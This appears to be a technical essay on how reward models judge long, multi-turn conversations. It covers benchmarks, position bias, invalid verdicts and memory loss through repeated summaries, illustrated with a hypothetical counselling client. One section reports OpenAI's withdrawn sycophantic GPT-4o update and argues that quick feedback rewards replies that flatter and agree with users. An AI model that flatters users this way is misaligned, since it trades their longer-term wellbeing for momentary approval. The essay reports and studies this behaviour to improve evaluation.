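Adding history to a preference pair doesn't make the difference between the candidates less local, and spreading that difference over several turns doesn't restore a promise that the prompt omits. The synthetic conversations from Graf and colleagues add history, but each ends with a self-contained request, so a rater can often choose between the replies without reading the earlier turns.

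The extra turns still helped the model answer late in a conversation. Graf and colleagues trained Olmo 3 7B, an open language model, directly on preference pairs. A judge then compared the model's replies late in a conversation with its replies to the same requests sent alone. When the training data had no multi-turn conversations, the judge preferred the late replies 35.0% of the time. Adding 10,000 synthetic conversations raised this to 41.2%. Equal quality would give about 50%. The experiment measures how well a language model answers after up to seven earlier user messages, but it does not test whether a reward model would notice drift.

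### Pairs that differ over several turns

*MUSIC*, which appeared in December 2025, tackles the local difference directly. It generates pairs of conversations in which one is worse at every new turn, without human annotators:

1. Take a conversation from an existing dataset, choose a turn at random, and keep everything up to that turn as a shared opening.
2. Make two copies. In each copy, a language model playing the user writes the next message.
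3. In the "chosen" copy, a model playing the assistant answers normally. In the "rejected" copy, a hidden prompt instructs it to invent a related but different request and answer that one well.
4. Add each message and reply to its own copy, leave out the hidden prompt, and repeat for up to five turns.

If Ines asks what to do when nobody responds to her question, for example, the rejected reply might give sound, well-written advice about being interrupted instead of answering her question. The next user message responds to that reply, so the two conversations increasingly differ in both the user's and the assistant's messages. When a reward model compares them, only the shared opening cancels out.

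The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro to play both roles. After removing conversations longer than 2,048 tokens, they had about 73,000 pairs from the original Skywork dataset and 31,000 new ones. They fine-tuned two scalar reward models from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, one on the original pairs and the other on both sets.

Each reward model guided conversations that started from 1,000 prompts. At each of three turns, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct wrote two, four or eight candidate replies, and the reward model chose one to continue the conversation. Gemini 1.5 Pro then compared the finished conversations, seeing each pair in both orders to reduce position bias. It preferred the conversations guided by the model with the additional training data, and that model's advantage generally grew with the number of candidates.

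The additional data did not harm performance on short contexts. Overall accuracy on RewardBench rose from 85.7% to 87.2%, mostly because reasoning accuracy rose from 78.6% to 82.5%. Accuracy on ordinary chat barely changed, going from 91.9% to 91.6%.

These encouraging results don't show that the reward model learned to detect drift. Each rejected reply is off-target as soon as it appears, so the fault is a repeated local mistake rather than a gradual departure, and a model could learn to spot it from any one turn. In the three-turn test, the reward model also chose between replies with the same history, so a(history) cancels. The test therefore measures whether choices improve at each turn, but doesn't measure whether the reward model can tell which of two whole conversations is better.

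The comparison also lacks a reward model trained on 31,000 extra pairs that differ only in the last turn, so some of the gain may come from the extra data alone. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only judge of the multi-turn conversations and had also written both sides of the new training data, so the reward model may have partly learned Gemini 1.5 Pro's preferences. The researchers acknowledge that they relied on LLMs and that the effect on much longer conversations is unknown. The method used at most five simulated turns and 2,048 tokens, far short of the length of a case like Ines's.

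### Judging a reply or a whole conversation

*INTERMT* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of 32,459 human preference annotations for conversations that mix text and images. Annotators first rated individual turns on qualities such as contextual coherence, then rated the whole conversation on qualities such as awareness of context and completion of the crucial steps.

Chen and colleagues used these judgments to train reward models in two ways. A *prefix preference* compares two possible next replies, y⁺ and y⁻, after the same history z. A *chain preference* compares two whole conversations, w⁺ and w⁻, that start from the same question x. With σ for the logistic function, the losses for a single pair are:

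Prefix preference: −log σ(s(z, y⁺) − s(z, y⁻))

Chain preference: −log σ(s(x, w⁺) − s(x, w⁻))

The first loss cancels everything that depends only on the history, while the second cancels only what depends on the opening question. This difference seems to favour chain preferences for detecting drift, but Chen and colleagues found that modelling preferences turn by turn generally captured human judgments better than modelling whole conversations.

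One likely reason is that a label for a whole conversation doesn't identify the turn that went wrong. If Ines's assistant takes 120 turns and a rater marks the conversation as worse, the reward model has to infer which turns mattered. Labels for single replies are more precise, but they can miss consequences that appear later, which is why *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) argues for conversation-level feedback. *RankJudge* (2026) makes whole-conversation comparisons more precise by placing a single flaw in one turn of the worse conversation.

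Other findings from Chen and colleagues show why turn-level judgments aren't enough. Some conversations drifted from the user's aim and left out crucial steps even though the individual replies scored well. Judgments of whole conversations helped predict judgments of single turns more than the reverse. Training reward models on the first few turns improved their judgments of later turns, but the improvement was smaller for more distant turns.

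Replacing the human raters with AI would have been difficult. AI annotators agreed with people about 60% of the time on single turns and much less often on whole conversations. In a separate test, models such as GPT-4.1 and o4-mini chose between two candidates and averaged only 50 to 55% accuracy on both single turns and whole conversations. Newer models may do better, and the images make these results an imperfect guide to counselling in text.

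### Feedback that comes too soon

A rater can read an entire conversation and still judge it too early. Ines might give candidate B a thumbs-up because she is relieved to have three finished sentences. On Monday she reads them aloud, becomes anxious and stops. Longer preference pairs would not prevent this mistake if she still rated them before Monday.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that labels from a single session often "overemphasize immediate affect repair and conversational smoothness", so training favours replies that soothe and agree even when they harm the user later. Tests that cover only a single session miss harms such as growing reliance on the assistant.

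This account is plausible, but the paper has weaker evidence for the cause than for the problem. It is a position paper that relies on other work. The studies it cites report that language models flatter users and endorse doubtful claims more often than people do, which fits the argument but doesn't isolate the effect of when feedback is given. The paper also cites press reports of people losing touch with reality over days or weeks of conversation. These reports show that harm can accumulate, but as individual cases they cannot show how common the harm is or which part of training produced it.

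A better test would vary only the timing of feedback. *RLHS* (2025) makes this comparison for assistants that advise on decisions such as purchases. The evaluator rates the conversation either immediately or after the user acts on the advice and a language model simulates the outcome. For Ines, the delayed rating of candidate B would come after a simulated Monday meeting. The result would depend on how realistic the simulation was.

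Anderson and colleagues also cite OpenAI's withdrawal of the sycophantic GPT-4o update in 2025. OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, directly supports them. The company admitted that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

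OpenAI's longer account, published on 2 May, is more cautious. The company attributes the sycophancy to a combination of several changes but calls this explanation an "early assessment". It also found that ChatGPT's memory of users worsened sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither account reports the effect of removing only the reward signal based on thumbs ratings.

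The episode is therefore moderate evidence that quick feedback can reward the wrong behaviour, but much weaker evidence about preference pairs, because a thumbs-up rates one reply without comparing it to another. The fault was also not a slow drift within a conversation. OpenAI completed the rollout on a Friday and had recognised the problem by Sunday. Yet results had looked good in the trial before launch, which tracked thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A fault that takes six weekly sessions to emerge would be even harder to catch in such a trial.

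## How reward models judge when the context is long

A preference pair can include all six of Ines's sessions and still reveal little about consistency. If a reward model prefers candidate B, it may have missed the promise about scripts among a hundred other turns. Or it may have used the promise correctly but rated three ready-made sentences more highly. More training on long inputs could fix the first problem but not the second.

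A long test therefore measures two abilities at once. *Reading* means finding the relevant parts of a long input and combining them. *Judging* means deciding, given those parts, which reply is better. A tester can separate the two by shortening the prompt to only Ines's request about scripts, her remark about weekends and her latest message, then presenting the same two candidate replies.

| With the relevant passages only | With the full history | Likely problem |
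|---|---|---|
| Prefers A | Prefers A | None on this pair |
| Prefers A | Prefers B | Reading |
| Prefers B | Prefers B | Judging, and perhaps reading too |
| Prefers B | Prefers A | Chance, or the short version left out something important |

Any single pair could be luck, so a benchmark needs many of them.

### Accuracy on long documents

In *LongRM* (October 2025), Tang, Ji and colleagues presented Long-RewardBench, the first broad test of reward models on contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. They built it from existing collections of long documents, code and maths problems. It has 1,000 preference pairs and 900 items that require ranking two to four responses.

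The labels come from automatic metrics. For summaries, the researchers used ROUGE-L, which measures how much a response's wording overlaps with a reference. To get worse responses, they often removed the documents that held the answer, cut away part of the source, or added thousands of tokens of distracting text before a model answered. The chosen response usually scored 40 to 80% higher than the rejected one, so most pairs should be easy for a judge that has read the context. Word overlap is a crude standard, though, and some good summaries may have been rejected because they used different words.

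In a first experiment, four generative judges compared answers to questions about a single document and to synthetic reasoning problems, with 150 items in each of seven length ranges. Below 1,000 tokens most did well, and Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B was right on nearly 100% of the document questions. At 4,000 tokens all four fell below 50% accuracy, and none recovered consistently at greater lengths. Qwen3-8B did about as well as the 70-billion-parameter models, so size alone did not solve the problem. If each of Ines's turns takes 150 tokens, the history before candidates A and B is about 15,000 tokens.

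The collapse at 4,000 tokens was not universal. On the full set of tasks, nine of the twelve models that Tang and colleagues tested without extra training scored above 50% at that length. Llama-3.3-70B scored 74.9% there but fell to 36.5% at 128,000 tokens, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 57.9% to 80.9% over the same range.

Longer inputs are unlikely to have made judging easier for Gemini. The mix of tasks changes with length, so any comparison between lengths also compares different tasks. Questions about a single document make up 119 of the benchmark's 265 items at 128,000 tokens but only 17 of its 445 items at 4,000 tokens, where summaries and safety questions are much more common.

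### Why scores fall below chance

Guessing earns 50% on a preference pair, yet Gemma-2-27B-IT scored 44.0% at 4,000 tokens, 13.6% at 8,000 and zero from 16,000 upwards. To get every pair wrong by judging, a model would have to recognise the better response and then reject it. A score of zero more likely means that the model gave no usable verdict:

observed accuracy = share of items with a usable verdict × accuracy on those items

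A judge that gives a usable verdict on 60% of items, and is right on 75% of those, scores 45% overall. On its own, that score looks slightly worse than random guessing between two options.

Tang and colleagues found two common failures in the judges' outputs. With long inputs, judges often ignored the required format or gave verdicts unrelated to the context. They also gave verdicts that contradicted their own explanations. For example, a judge might explain that candidate B breaks the promise to Ines, then give B as its verdict. The researchers infer that the judges still have the basic ability to evaluate. That is plausible when the explanation is right and the verdict is wrong, but an unreadable answer doesn't show which response the judge would have chosen.

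Counting invalid (unreadable) answers separately can change which model looks better. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) does this for a benchmark of long responses. When picking the best of four responses, Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B scored 25.1%, but 68.8% of its answers were invalid, and about 80% of the rest were right. Selene-1-Mini-Llama-3.1-8B scored 57.3% with 7.9% invalid answers, so about 62% of its valid answers were right. Skywork-Critic's low score mainly reflects a failure to follow the format, though it might not score 80% if all its answers were valid, because its valid answers may have fallen on easier items.

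Scalar reward models avoid this failure because they always return a number, but they can still go wrong if the input exceeds their context window, the maximum length of text they can take in.

### Teaching judges to find what matters

Tang and colleagues applied two standard methods for enlarging the context window to Con-J-Qwen2-7B, a generative judge with a 32,000-token window. Both methods improved its accuracy on long inputs but significantly lowered its accuracy on the short pairs in RewardBench.

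Their own method, LongRM, has two stages. The first teaches a judge to find the relevant passages:

1. Identify the passages in a long context that matter for the judgement, and set the rest aside.
2. Have a strong model judge the candidates using only those passages, and explain its verdict.
3. Put the discarded text back until the context reaches the target length.
4. Train the reward model to produce the same verdict and explanation from the full context.

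In Ines's case, the strong model would receive the request about scripts and the two candidates, but not the other hundred or so turns. Its verdict is more reliable because its input is short. The reward model then has to reach the same verdict with those turns restored, so it must learn to find the request itself. The researchers also mixed in ordinary short preference data to preserve the reward model's existing skills.

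The second stage trains verdicts and explanations to agree. Several strong models score each candidate separately and explain their scores, and a majority vote decides which candidate is better. An explanation that fits the consensus becomes the winning judgement J⁺, while explanations that conflict with it become losing judgements J⁻. The loss for one item is:

−log σ( (β / |J⁺|) × log π(J⁺) − (β / (V × |J⁻|)) × Σ log π(J⁻) − γ )

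Here π(J) is the probability that the reward model writes judgement J for the given context and candidates, and |J| is the judgement's length in tokens. V is the number of losing judgements, set to 2. The scale β is 0.5, and γ, set to 2.5, is the margin by which the winner should lead. The logistic function σ is the same as in the Bradley-Terry formula, but the preference here is between two judgements of the replies, not between the replies.

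Accuracy on long pairs, averaged over six lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, rose for all four models:

| Model | Long pairs, before | Long pairs, after | RewardBench, before | RewardBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B | 30.7% | 58.4% | 84.4% | 84.3% |
| Selene-Mini-Llama-3.1-8B | 56.5% | 63.9% | 82.1% | 82.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 45.5% | 61.0% | 70.6% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.4% | 62.1% | 81.5% | 78.1% |

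Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 61.1% on the same pairs, so the small models had roughly caught up with it. Qwen2.5-72B still scored higher, at 65.5%, without extra training.

Much of the gain may come from learning to give a valid answer. After training, Con-J-Qwen2-7B's accuracy stayed at 65.4% at 4,000 tokens and barely changed at 8,000, but it rose from 0.8% to 73.9% at 128,000. Bad judgement can't explain a starting point of 0.8%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also improved at 4,000 tokens, from 48.5% to 62.7%, which could reflect better formatting, better judgement or both. When the researchers adapted their data to two scalar reward models, accuracy rose by only about two points. They attribute this to the models' already high accuracy and the modest amount of training data. The scalar models also had no format failures to fix, which may be another reason.

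The method also depends on someone picking out the relevant passages. This is easy for a broken promise but much harder for drift, because the person choosing must already have noticed the drift. LongRM should therefore transfer more easily to stated facts and instructions than to gradual change.

### Judging how well a model keeps its memory

Long-RewardBench contains documents rather than long conversations. MemoryRewardBench, from the same group, is closer to Ines's case. Its 2,400 items are split equally among reasoning over long texts, understanding long dialogues, and writing long texts under constraints. The judge receives the original material, two records of how a model updated its memory while working through that material, and the outcome of each. It must choose the better record and explain why.

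Tang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of pair. In an *outcome-based* pair, only the chosen memory leads to a correct answer. In a *process-based* pair, both memories lead to correct answers, but one is better maintained. For dialogues, they made the worse memory by skipping updates for some turns.

Suppose two memories both record that Ines cares for her father at weekends, but only one records her request about scripts. Either memory would support a correct answer to a question about her weekends. The omission would not matter until session six, when the assistant writes her a script. A process-based pair tests whether a judge detects such an omission before it causes a wrong answer.

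The thirteen judges all had context windows of at least 128,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.5 came first with 74.75% overall. Dialogue was the hardest of the three tasks for every model, and the best dialogue score, also from Claude Opus 4.5, was 68.25%. Newer models often beat larger, older ones. For example, Qwen3-4B scored 52.42% overall, slightly above Qwen2.5-72B at 51.79%.

The dialogue average combines very different results for two memory systems, Mem0 and A-Mem. Mem0 keeps summaries without labels. All thirteen judges scored below 50% on its process-based pairs, with Claude Opus 4.5 highest at 45.9%. There were only 159 such pairs, so that result is compatible with guessing. A-Mem adds topic tags such as "personal-communication". Claude Opus 4.5 scored 84.3% on A-Mem's process-based pairs and 70.6% on its outcome-based pairs.

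The tags seem to explain part of this difference. Removing them from A-Mem's memories lowered GLM-4.5-Air's accuracy from 75.9% to 62.0%. The removal did not change which memory was better, so the tags had mostly made the records easier to read.

Tang and colleagues again counted an answer as wrong when their program could not extract a verdict from it. Qwen2.5-7B's 31.6% on dialogue is therefore no evidence that it prefers badly kept memories, because it may have failed to give a readable verdict on many items.

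### Swapping the positions

In MemoryRewardBench, Tang and colleagues also ran several judges twice, reversing the order of the candidates the second time. Verdicts were stable on outcome-based pairs, but on process-based pairs the judges tended to favour whichever record came first. Both answers in a process-based pair are correct, so the judge has no wrong answer to reject and must rely on subtler differences, which leaves more room for position bias.

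On the dialogue items, Llama-3.3-70B was right 58.6% of the time when the better record came first and 27.5% when it came second. GLM-4.5-Air showed a smaller effect in the opposite direction, and was right 52.4% of the time when the better record came first and 63.4% when it came second. Testers therefore can't correct for position bias by assuming that every judge favours the first record.

Shuffling the candidates keeps position bias from favouring either label, but it also hides the bias. A judge that always picks the first candidate scores about 50%, the same as one that guesses at random. Running each pair in both orders separates the two, because the first judge changes its preferred candidate on every pair and the guessing judge does so on about half. If a pair counts only when the judge is right in both orders, guessing scores about 25% and always picking the first candidate scores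 0%.

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges preferred the same text when the order of a pair of long texts was swapped. GPT-5.2 picked the same position in both orders on 46.0% of creative writing pairs and 55.6% of medical review pairs, about as often as if it had chosen at random. Kimi-K2.6 did so on only 10.6% and 23.3%. The texts averaged 3,500 to 4,800 tokens, far shorter than a long counselling history.

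### Judges released in 2026

The strongest new judges no longer lose accuracy sharply at 4,000 tokens. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested several on 243 pairs from Long-RewardBench. GPT-5.6 scored 81.3% without reasoning and 82.7% with it, and its accuracy stayed near 81% from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 73.0% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.8%. These scores count unanswered items as wrong, so they don't establish that Opus 5.5 has worse judgement.

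GPT-5.6 still got almost one pair in five wrong, though faulty labels may account for some of these errors. Subramanian also presented the long pairs in only one order, so the effect of order on GPT-5.6's verdicts for these pairs is unknown. On JudgeBench, a set of shorter pairs, swapping the order changed 1.4% of its verdicts with reasoning and 9.7% without. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that stronger judges have less position bias but still have some.

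In the same experiments, Subramanian mainly studied *decision models*, which return a probability for each option without writing any text. On five benchmarks of mostly short inputs, three decision models (Jev 1.14, DReX-Max and pplx-decider 1.2) were statistically indistinguishable from GPT-5.6 without reasoning, but on the long pairs they trailed it by 10 to 12 points. This gap is what one would expect if the three models judge about as well as GPT-5.6 but read long inputs less well, although the tasks differ as well as the lengths.

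Another decision model, d1-ultra, scored only 45.9% on the long pairs. Its context window holds 32,000 tokens, and it left 92 of the 243 items unanswered. It was right on about 74% of the items it did answer. It might be a reasonable choice for scoring short conversations, but a developer with a six-session history would need to know about the context limit.

Other recent models also have trouble reading long texts. *General Decision Models* (October 2026) tested Jev, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 on questions about long texts, and reports that Jev's accuracy fell from 93.5% on texts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to 74.5% at around 20,000. All three models did worst when the sentence they needed was near the middle of the text. Ines describes her dispensing error and the rule she drew from it near the middle of her history.

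Finding one passage is also much easier than combining several. *Highlight-Then-Summarize* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 100 on MRCR, which requires precise retrieval, but only 26.5 on AA-LCR, which requires combining information from across a long input. GPT-5.5 scored 92.4 on MRCR and 52.3 on AA-LCR. The paper capped outputs at 4,000 tokens, which may have lowered scores for models that reason at length. Still, the gap matters for detecting drift, which requires comparing several passages.

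Some reading failures disappear when a model can work through the text in pieces. In *LongHarness Bench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol answered 64% of questions correctly when it read inputs of 128,000 tokens directly. It answered 70 to 86% correctly with *harnesses*, programs that help a model process its input over several steps. A harness that reached 86% on those questions reached only 68% on other tasks of similar length, so length alone does not determine how hard an input is.

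Judges can also fail when the text is fairly short. In one of Chen and colleagues' tasks, judges had to decide whether a model's analysis, about 3,000 tokens long on average, had reached the right answer. Their average accuracy was 54.9%. It rose to 81.7% when they had a reference answer, even though this made the input longer. The judges could evidently find the final answer in the analysis, but without a reference they could not reliably tell whether it was correct.

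The best judge in that study averaged 67.4% accuracy across all the tasks. In three of the six datasets, accuracy fell as the texts grew longer, but it did not fall consistently in the others.

### Designing a test that separates the two

The most direct way to measure how well a reward model reads long text is to keep the judgement the same and vary only the length. Huang and colleagues did this with generated responses of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They inserted false or harmful statements into one copy of each response and matching true or harmless statements at the same places in the other. They varied the length and the position of the errors but not the kind of error.

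GPT-4o became less accurate as responses grew longer, even though longer responses contained more errors to notice, at one per 1,000 tokens. It missed more errors in the middle of a response than near either end. The scalar model Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 was steadier across lengths but did better when errors came late.

A tester can also hold the length fixed and move the distracting material. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), models searched a long list of words for a target sequence, and the list also contained decoys that almost fit the target's description. When the decoys were close to the target, models did at least as well as they had without decoys. When the same decoys were scattered through the list, accuracy fell sharply. The models could tell the target from a decoy once they had located the right part of the list, so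 the difficult part was searching the whole list.

In Ines's example, a tester could keep her request, her latest message and candidates A and B the same, and add ordinary conversation to make versions of 2,000, 8,000, 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. The tester could also vary whether the request comes early, in the middle or late. Someone would have to check the added conversation, because candidate A may no longer be better if Ines relaxes her request in one of the new turns.

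A test of drift needs several versions of the same dialogue. In each version, the assistant could go through the same steps, from suggesting a topic to writing all three sentences, with a different amount of unrelated conversation between them. If a judge recognises the drift only when the steps are close together, it has trouble reading long contexts. If it misses the drift in every version, it probably doesn't treat the gradual change as a fault.

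Each version should run in both orders, with unanswered items in a separate column. Yang and colleagues also recommend keeping a log of how the program extracted each verdict and what it did when extraction failed. Some programs fill in a default choice, which can look like a real preference. With invented figures, the results for one judge might look like this:

| Length | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders | Verdict changes with order | No readable verdict in at least one order |
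|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 84% | 6% | 8% | 2% |
| 32,000 tokens | 60% | 7% | 13% | 20% |

The share of pairs that this judge gets right in both orders falls by 24 points. Of those points, 18 come from unreadable verdicts, 5 from verdicts that change with the order of the replies, and 1 from preferring the worse reply in both orders. Its developer should start with the output format, since adding preference pairs about broken promises would address only that last point.

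## Building long test cases by progressive summarisation

A reward model that judges responses well can still fail a long test because it processes long input poorly. Testers can reduce that problem by shortening the history before the reward model sees it. PRMB does this with progressive summarisation, which adds each new stretch of dialogue to a running summary that replaces the transcript. The prompt stays short however many sessions have passed, but the reward model then depends on what the summariser kept.

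### The procedure

Zhou and colleagues maintain two summaries for each counselling case. The *short-term summary* covers the current session so far, including the client's recent emotional states and newly expressed thoughts. The *long-term summary* covers earlier sessions. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Start with both summaries empty.
2. During a session, fold the turns into the short-term summary as they accumulate.
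3. To make a test prompt at any point, join four parts: an instruction that defines the counsellor's role, the long-term summary, the short-term summary, and the most recent turns.
4. When the session ends, merge the short-term summary into the long-term summary and empty the short-term one.
5. Return to step 2 for the next session.

In Ines's first session, the earliest prompts contain little more than the role instruction and her opening messages. By session six, the long-term summary has been through five merges. Here is what a competent but forgetful summariser might write:

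| End of session | New in the long-term summary | What remains of her request about scripts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wants to speak once in every Monday meeting. Cares for her father at weekends. | Asked the counsellor not to write her words for her, because scripts have made her more anxious. |
| 2 | Fears that one error would show she is not up to the job. Will ask one question on Monday. | Does not want scripts. |
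| 3 | Asked her question and nobody reacted badly. Fear leads to silence, which leaves the fear untested. | Prefers to use her own words. |
| 4 | A dispensing error in her first year led to the rule that she must never make a mistake. | Is working on what to say in meetings. |
| 5 | Plan for bad weeks: write down the feared outcome, say one sentence anyway, compare the two. | Nothing. |

Each edit is defensible on its own, since the summariser has to make room for new material. But over successive edits, the summariser has reduced the promise to a preference, then to a topic, and finally left it out.

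When Ines reports her silence on Monday, the reward model receives the role instruction, the long-term summary, a line or two about the start of session six, and her latest message. Candidate A still has the advantage of returning to the plan from session five. But the strongest objection to candidate B is gone, because nothing in the prompt forbids three ready-made sentences. Only the note about her father counts against rehearsing on Saturday.

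### PRMB's cases and prompts

Zhou and colleagues collected cases from the American Psychological Association's website, CBT textbooks, and DiaCBT, a synthetic dataset of multi-session counselling. They kept 118 cases and made prompts at many points in each session, which yielded 13,893 prompts, or about 118 per case. Session six accounts for the largest share of prompts, at 19.6%.

Working with automatic thoughts accounts for 28.6% of the prompts. Weekly review and relapse prevention, where a good reply most obviously depends on earlier sessions, together account for about 7%. Other kinds of reply can also depend on earlier sessions, so these percentages don't measure how many items require that history.

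The summariser never sees the candidate replies. If it had seen candidate B, it would probably have kept Ines's request about scripts, since that request decides the case, and the summary would have pointed the reward model to the answer. The restriction also makes the test more realistic, because in use nobody writes a counselling summary with two particular future replies in mind.

It is less clear what the long-term summary preserves. Zhou and colleagues say it contains the client's presenting problems, core beliefs, recurring automatic thoughts and known distortions in thinking, along with the strategies the counsellor has introduced. The prompt in their appendix is narrower. It is for combining several summaries of parts of one session into a summary of that session, with two to four points under each of four headings: focus, progress, setbacks and next steps. Recurring automatic thoughts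 belong under setbacks, but no heading covers core beliefs, and the prompt has no place to insert the earlier long-term summary.

There are at least two ways to reconcile the prompt with the description. The researchers may have kept each session's summary separate, so that a prompt in session six could include up to 80 points from the first five sessions. Or they may have summarised the old long-term summary together with the new material, which would limit the whole history to 16 points. By session six, a detail from session one would have gone through one end-of-session summary in the first version and five in the second. Anyone who reuses the method should check the released code, because the two versions could lose very different amounts of detail.

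The headings are also limited to the client and the treatment. They omit the counsellor's promises and past behaviour, which are needed to test consistency.

### Origins in chatbot memory

Developers first used running summaries to help chatbots remember people between conversations. *Recursively Summarizing Enables Long-Term Dialogue Memory in Large Language Models* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier systems that maintained a set of summary sentences by replacing, appending and deleting them. Those systems needed training dialogues with labels for each operation. Another system, MemoryBank, summarised each session and compressed the results into a global summary, but did not revise a memory after storing it.

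Wang and colleagues' alternative was to have a language model rewrite the whole memory after every session. With S_i for session i, M_i for the memory after it, and P for the instructions, the method is:

M_0 = empty

M_i = LLM(S_i, M_(i−1), P)

The model is instructed to combine old and new information about the user's and the chatbot's personalities in at most 20 sentences. The chatbot then answers from the latest memory and the current session. Wang and colleagues report that, on two datasets of five-session conversations, this method produced more consistent replies than the memory methods they compared it with.

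Rewriting the memory lets it reflect changes in the user's circumstances. It also means that M_5 depends on session one only through M_1, M_2, M_3 and M_4. If one of those memories omits a detail, later memories can include it only if someone mentions it again.

Other researchers at the time treated summaries as a compromise. Jang, Boo and Kim (2023) generated 200,000 conversations of five sessions each for *Conversation Chronicles*, and trained a small chatbot that received a summary of each earlier session. They thought the full history was the best input in principle, but that processing it took too much computation.

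Zhou and colleagues credit their strategy to CogGPT, a 2024 system. Their innovation was to use a chatbot's memory technique to build test prompts. A chatbot that forgets Ines's request may give her a poor reply, but if the request is missing from a test prompt, the test may mark a good reward model as wrong.

### Reasons to summarise

Summaries save a lot of computation when a tester wants prompts from every stage of a conversation. Suppose a tester makes one prompt at each of Ines's 120 turns, and each turn takes 150 tokens. With full transcripts, the prompts contain about 1.07 million tokens of history, because each one repeats everything before it. If the summary and latest turns take 1,000 tokens per prompt, the total is 120,000. Writing the summaries also takes computation, but the tester can reuse them for every reward model.

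Many current judges can take in far more than Ines's 15,000 tokens, so fitting the history into the context window is a weaker reason to summarise it than it used to be. But a model may accept a long input and still use it poorly. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 500 questions about a user's past conversations with an assistant. GPT-4o answered 87.0% correctly when it received only the sessions with the evidence, and 60.6% when it received the whole history of about 115,000 tokens.

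*Locomo-Plus* (2026) found that models' recall of single, explicit facts held up as dialogues grew, but their performance on implicit constraints collapsed quickly. For example, Ines never asked to keep Saturdays free, so a reader has to infer it from her remark about her father. A good summary could make that remark easier to find.

Summaries also let researchers build tests without distributing whole transcripts. This could matter a great deal for the privacy of real clients, though it matters little for textbook or synthetic cases. The protection is only partial, because a summary of someone's core beliefs is also sensitive and the latest turns are still included word for word.

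Finally, summaries resemble the memory of some deployed assistants, including coding tools that use compaction. But PRMB merges at the end of a session, whereas *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) formalises compaction as happening when the history reaches a set fraction of the context limit, which may be in the middle of a task.

The resemblance helps most when the assistant and the reward model receive the same summary. If Ines's assistant receives the full transcript but the reward model receives a summary that omits her request, the assistant may decline to write a script for a good reason that is missing from the reward model's input. Training could then penalise the assistant for keeping its promise.

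Some evidence suggests that models often need less history than they receive. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, researchers replaced each earlier assistant reply with a one-sentence summary. The models' new replies were often as good as with the full conversation, and the reduced contexts were roughly an eighth as long. But the study left every user message intact, so Ines's request would have been kept word for word. The researchers also classified 36.4% of the later user messages as answerable without any history, whereas messages in six sessions of counselling are likely to depend more on what came before.

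### What repeated summaries lose

Suppose that a detail has a 0.9 chance of surviving each merge, and that the merges are independent. The chance that a detail from session one survives to session six is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9^5 ≈ 0.59

Candidate B conflicts with the request about scripts and the weekends with her father, both details from session one. If each detail survives independently of the other, the chance is about 0.35 that both reach session six and about 0.83 that at least one does. A reply that conflicts with only one detail would be harder to catch.

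In practice, some details are more likely to survive than others. If half of them always survive and the other half survive each merge with probability 0.8, the average survival rate for the first merge is still 0.9, but about 66% of the details remain after five merges. The lost details would mostly be ones that looked unimportant when the summariser processed them.

*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) measured such losses. The researchers placed 20 project constraints in an 88-turn conversation, such as a retry limit of 7 where a model would normally choose 3. They then summarised the conversation, added more work, and summarised the result again. After three rounds, an average of 46% of the constraints remained across five runs. This means about 77% survived each round, and if that rate stayed constant, 27% would remain after five rounds.

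The paper advocates a different kind of memory, and its constraints come from software projects, so the figure may not carry over to counselling. Its account of what happens next does seem relevant. The model returned to its default choices without reporting that anything was missing. When a user has trouble speaking up, an obvious default for an assistant is to offer a few sentences to read out, and Ines's request mattered because it ruled that out.

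In August 2024, Wu and colleagues tested ChatGPT by having annotators hold three to six sessions with it and then ask a question about them. ChatGPT running GPT-4o answered 57.7% of 97 questions correctly, compared with 91.8% when GPT-4o had the complete history in its prompt. ChatGPT usually recorded the relevant information promptly, but often altered it later while compressing the history. ChatGPT has changed since then, but any system that keeps rewriting its own notes can fail in the same way.

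In another experiment, Wu and colleagues replaced stored conversations with summaries or with short statements of fact. Accuracy generally fell, but statements of fact helped with questions that required information from several sessions, perhaps because they put similar information into a uniform format. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, produced the summaries and statements from the user's messages alone. A better summariser might lose less, but one given only the user's messages would struggle to record anything the assistant had promised.

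Some loss is unavoidable if the summary has a fixed maximum length. *You don't need long context* (2026) illustrates this with an agent that has to remember a growing series of coin tosses. There are 2^n possible series of n tosses, but at most V^B possible summaries of B tokens from a vocabulary of V tokens. Once 2^n is larger than V^B, at least two different series must share a summary, and the agent can't tell them apart. Conversations are much more predictable than coin tosses, so a good summariser can keep most of what matters, though it has to guess what will matter later.

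Summarising usually loses exact wording first. If "Please don't write it for me" is summarised as "prefers her own words", an instruction becomes a preference. Tone is also easily lost, and PRMB's printed prompt removes it by design, requiring objective, neutral and professional language. But tone can be evidence of what a user meant. Ines may have relaxed her rule if she accepted the assistant's rewording with obvious relief, or given up on objecting if she accepted it flatly.

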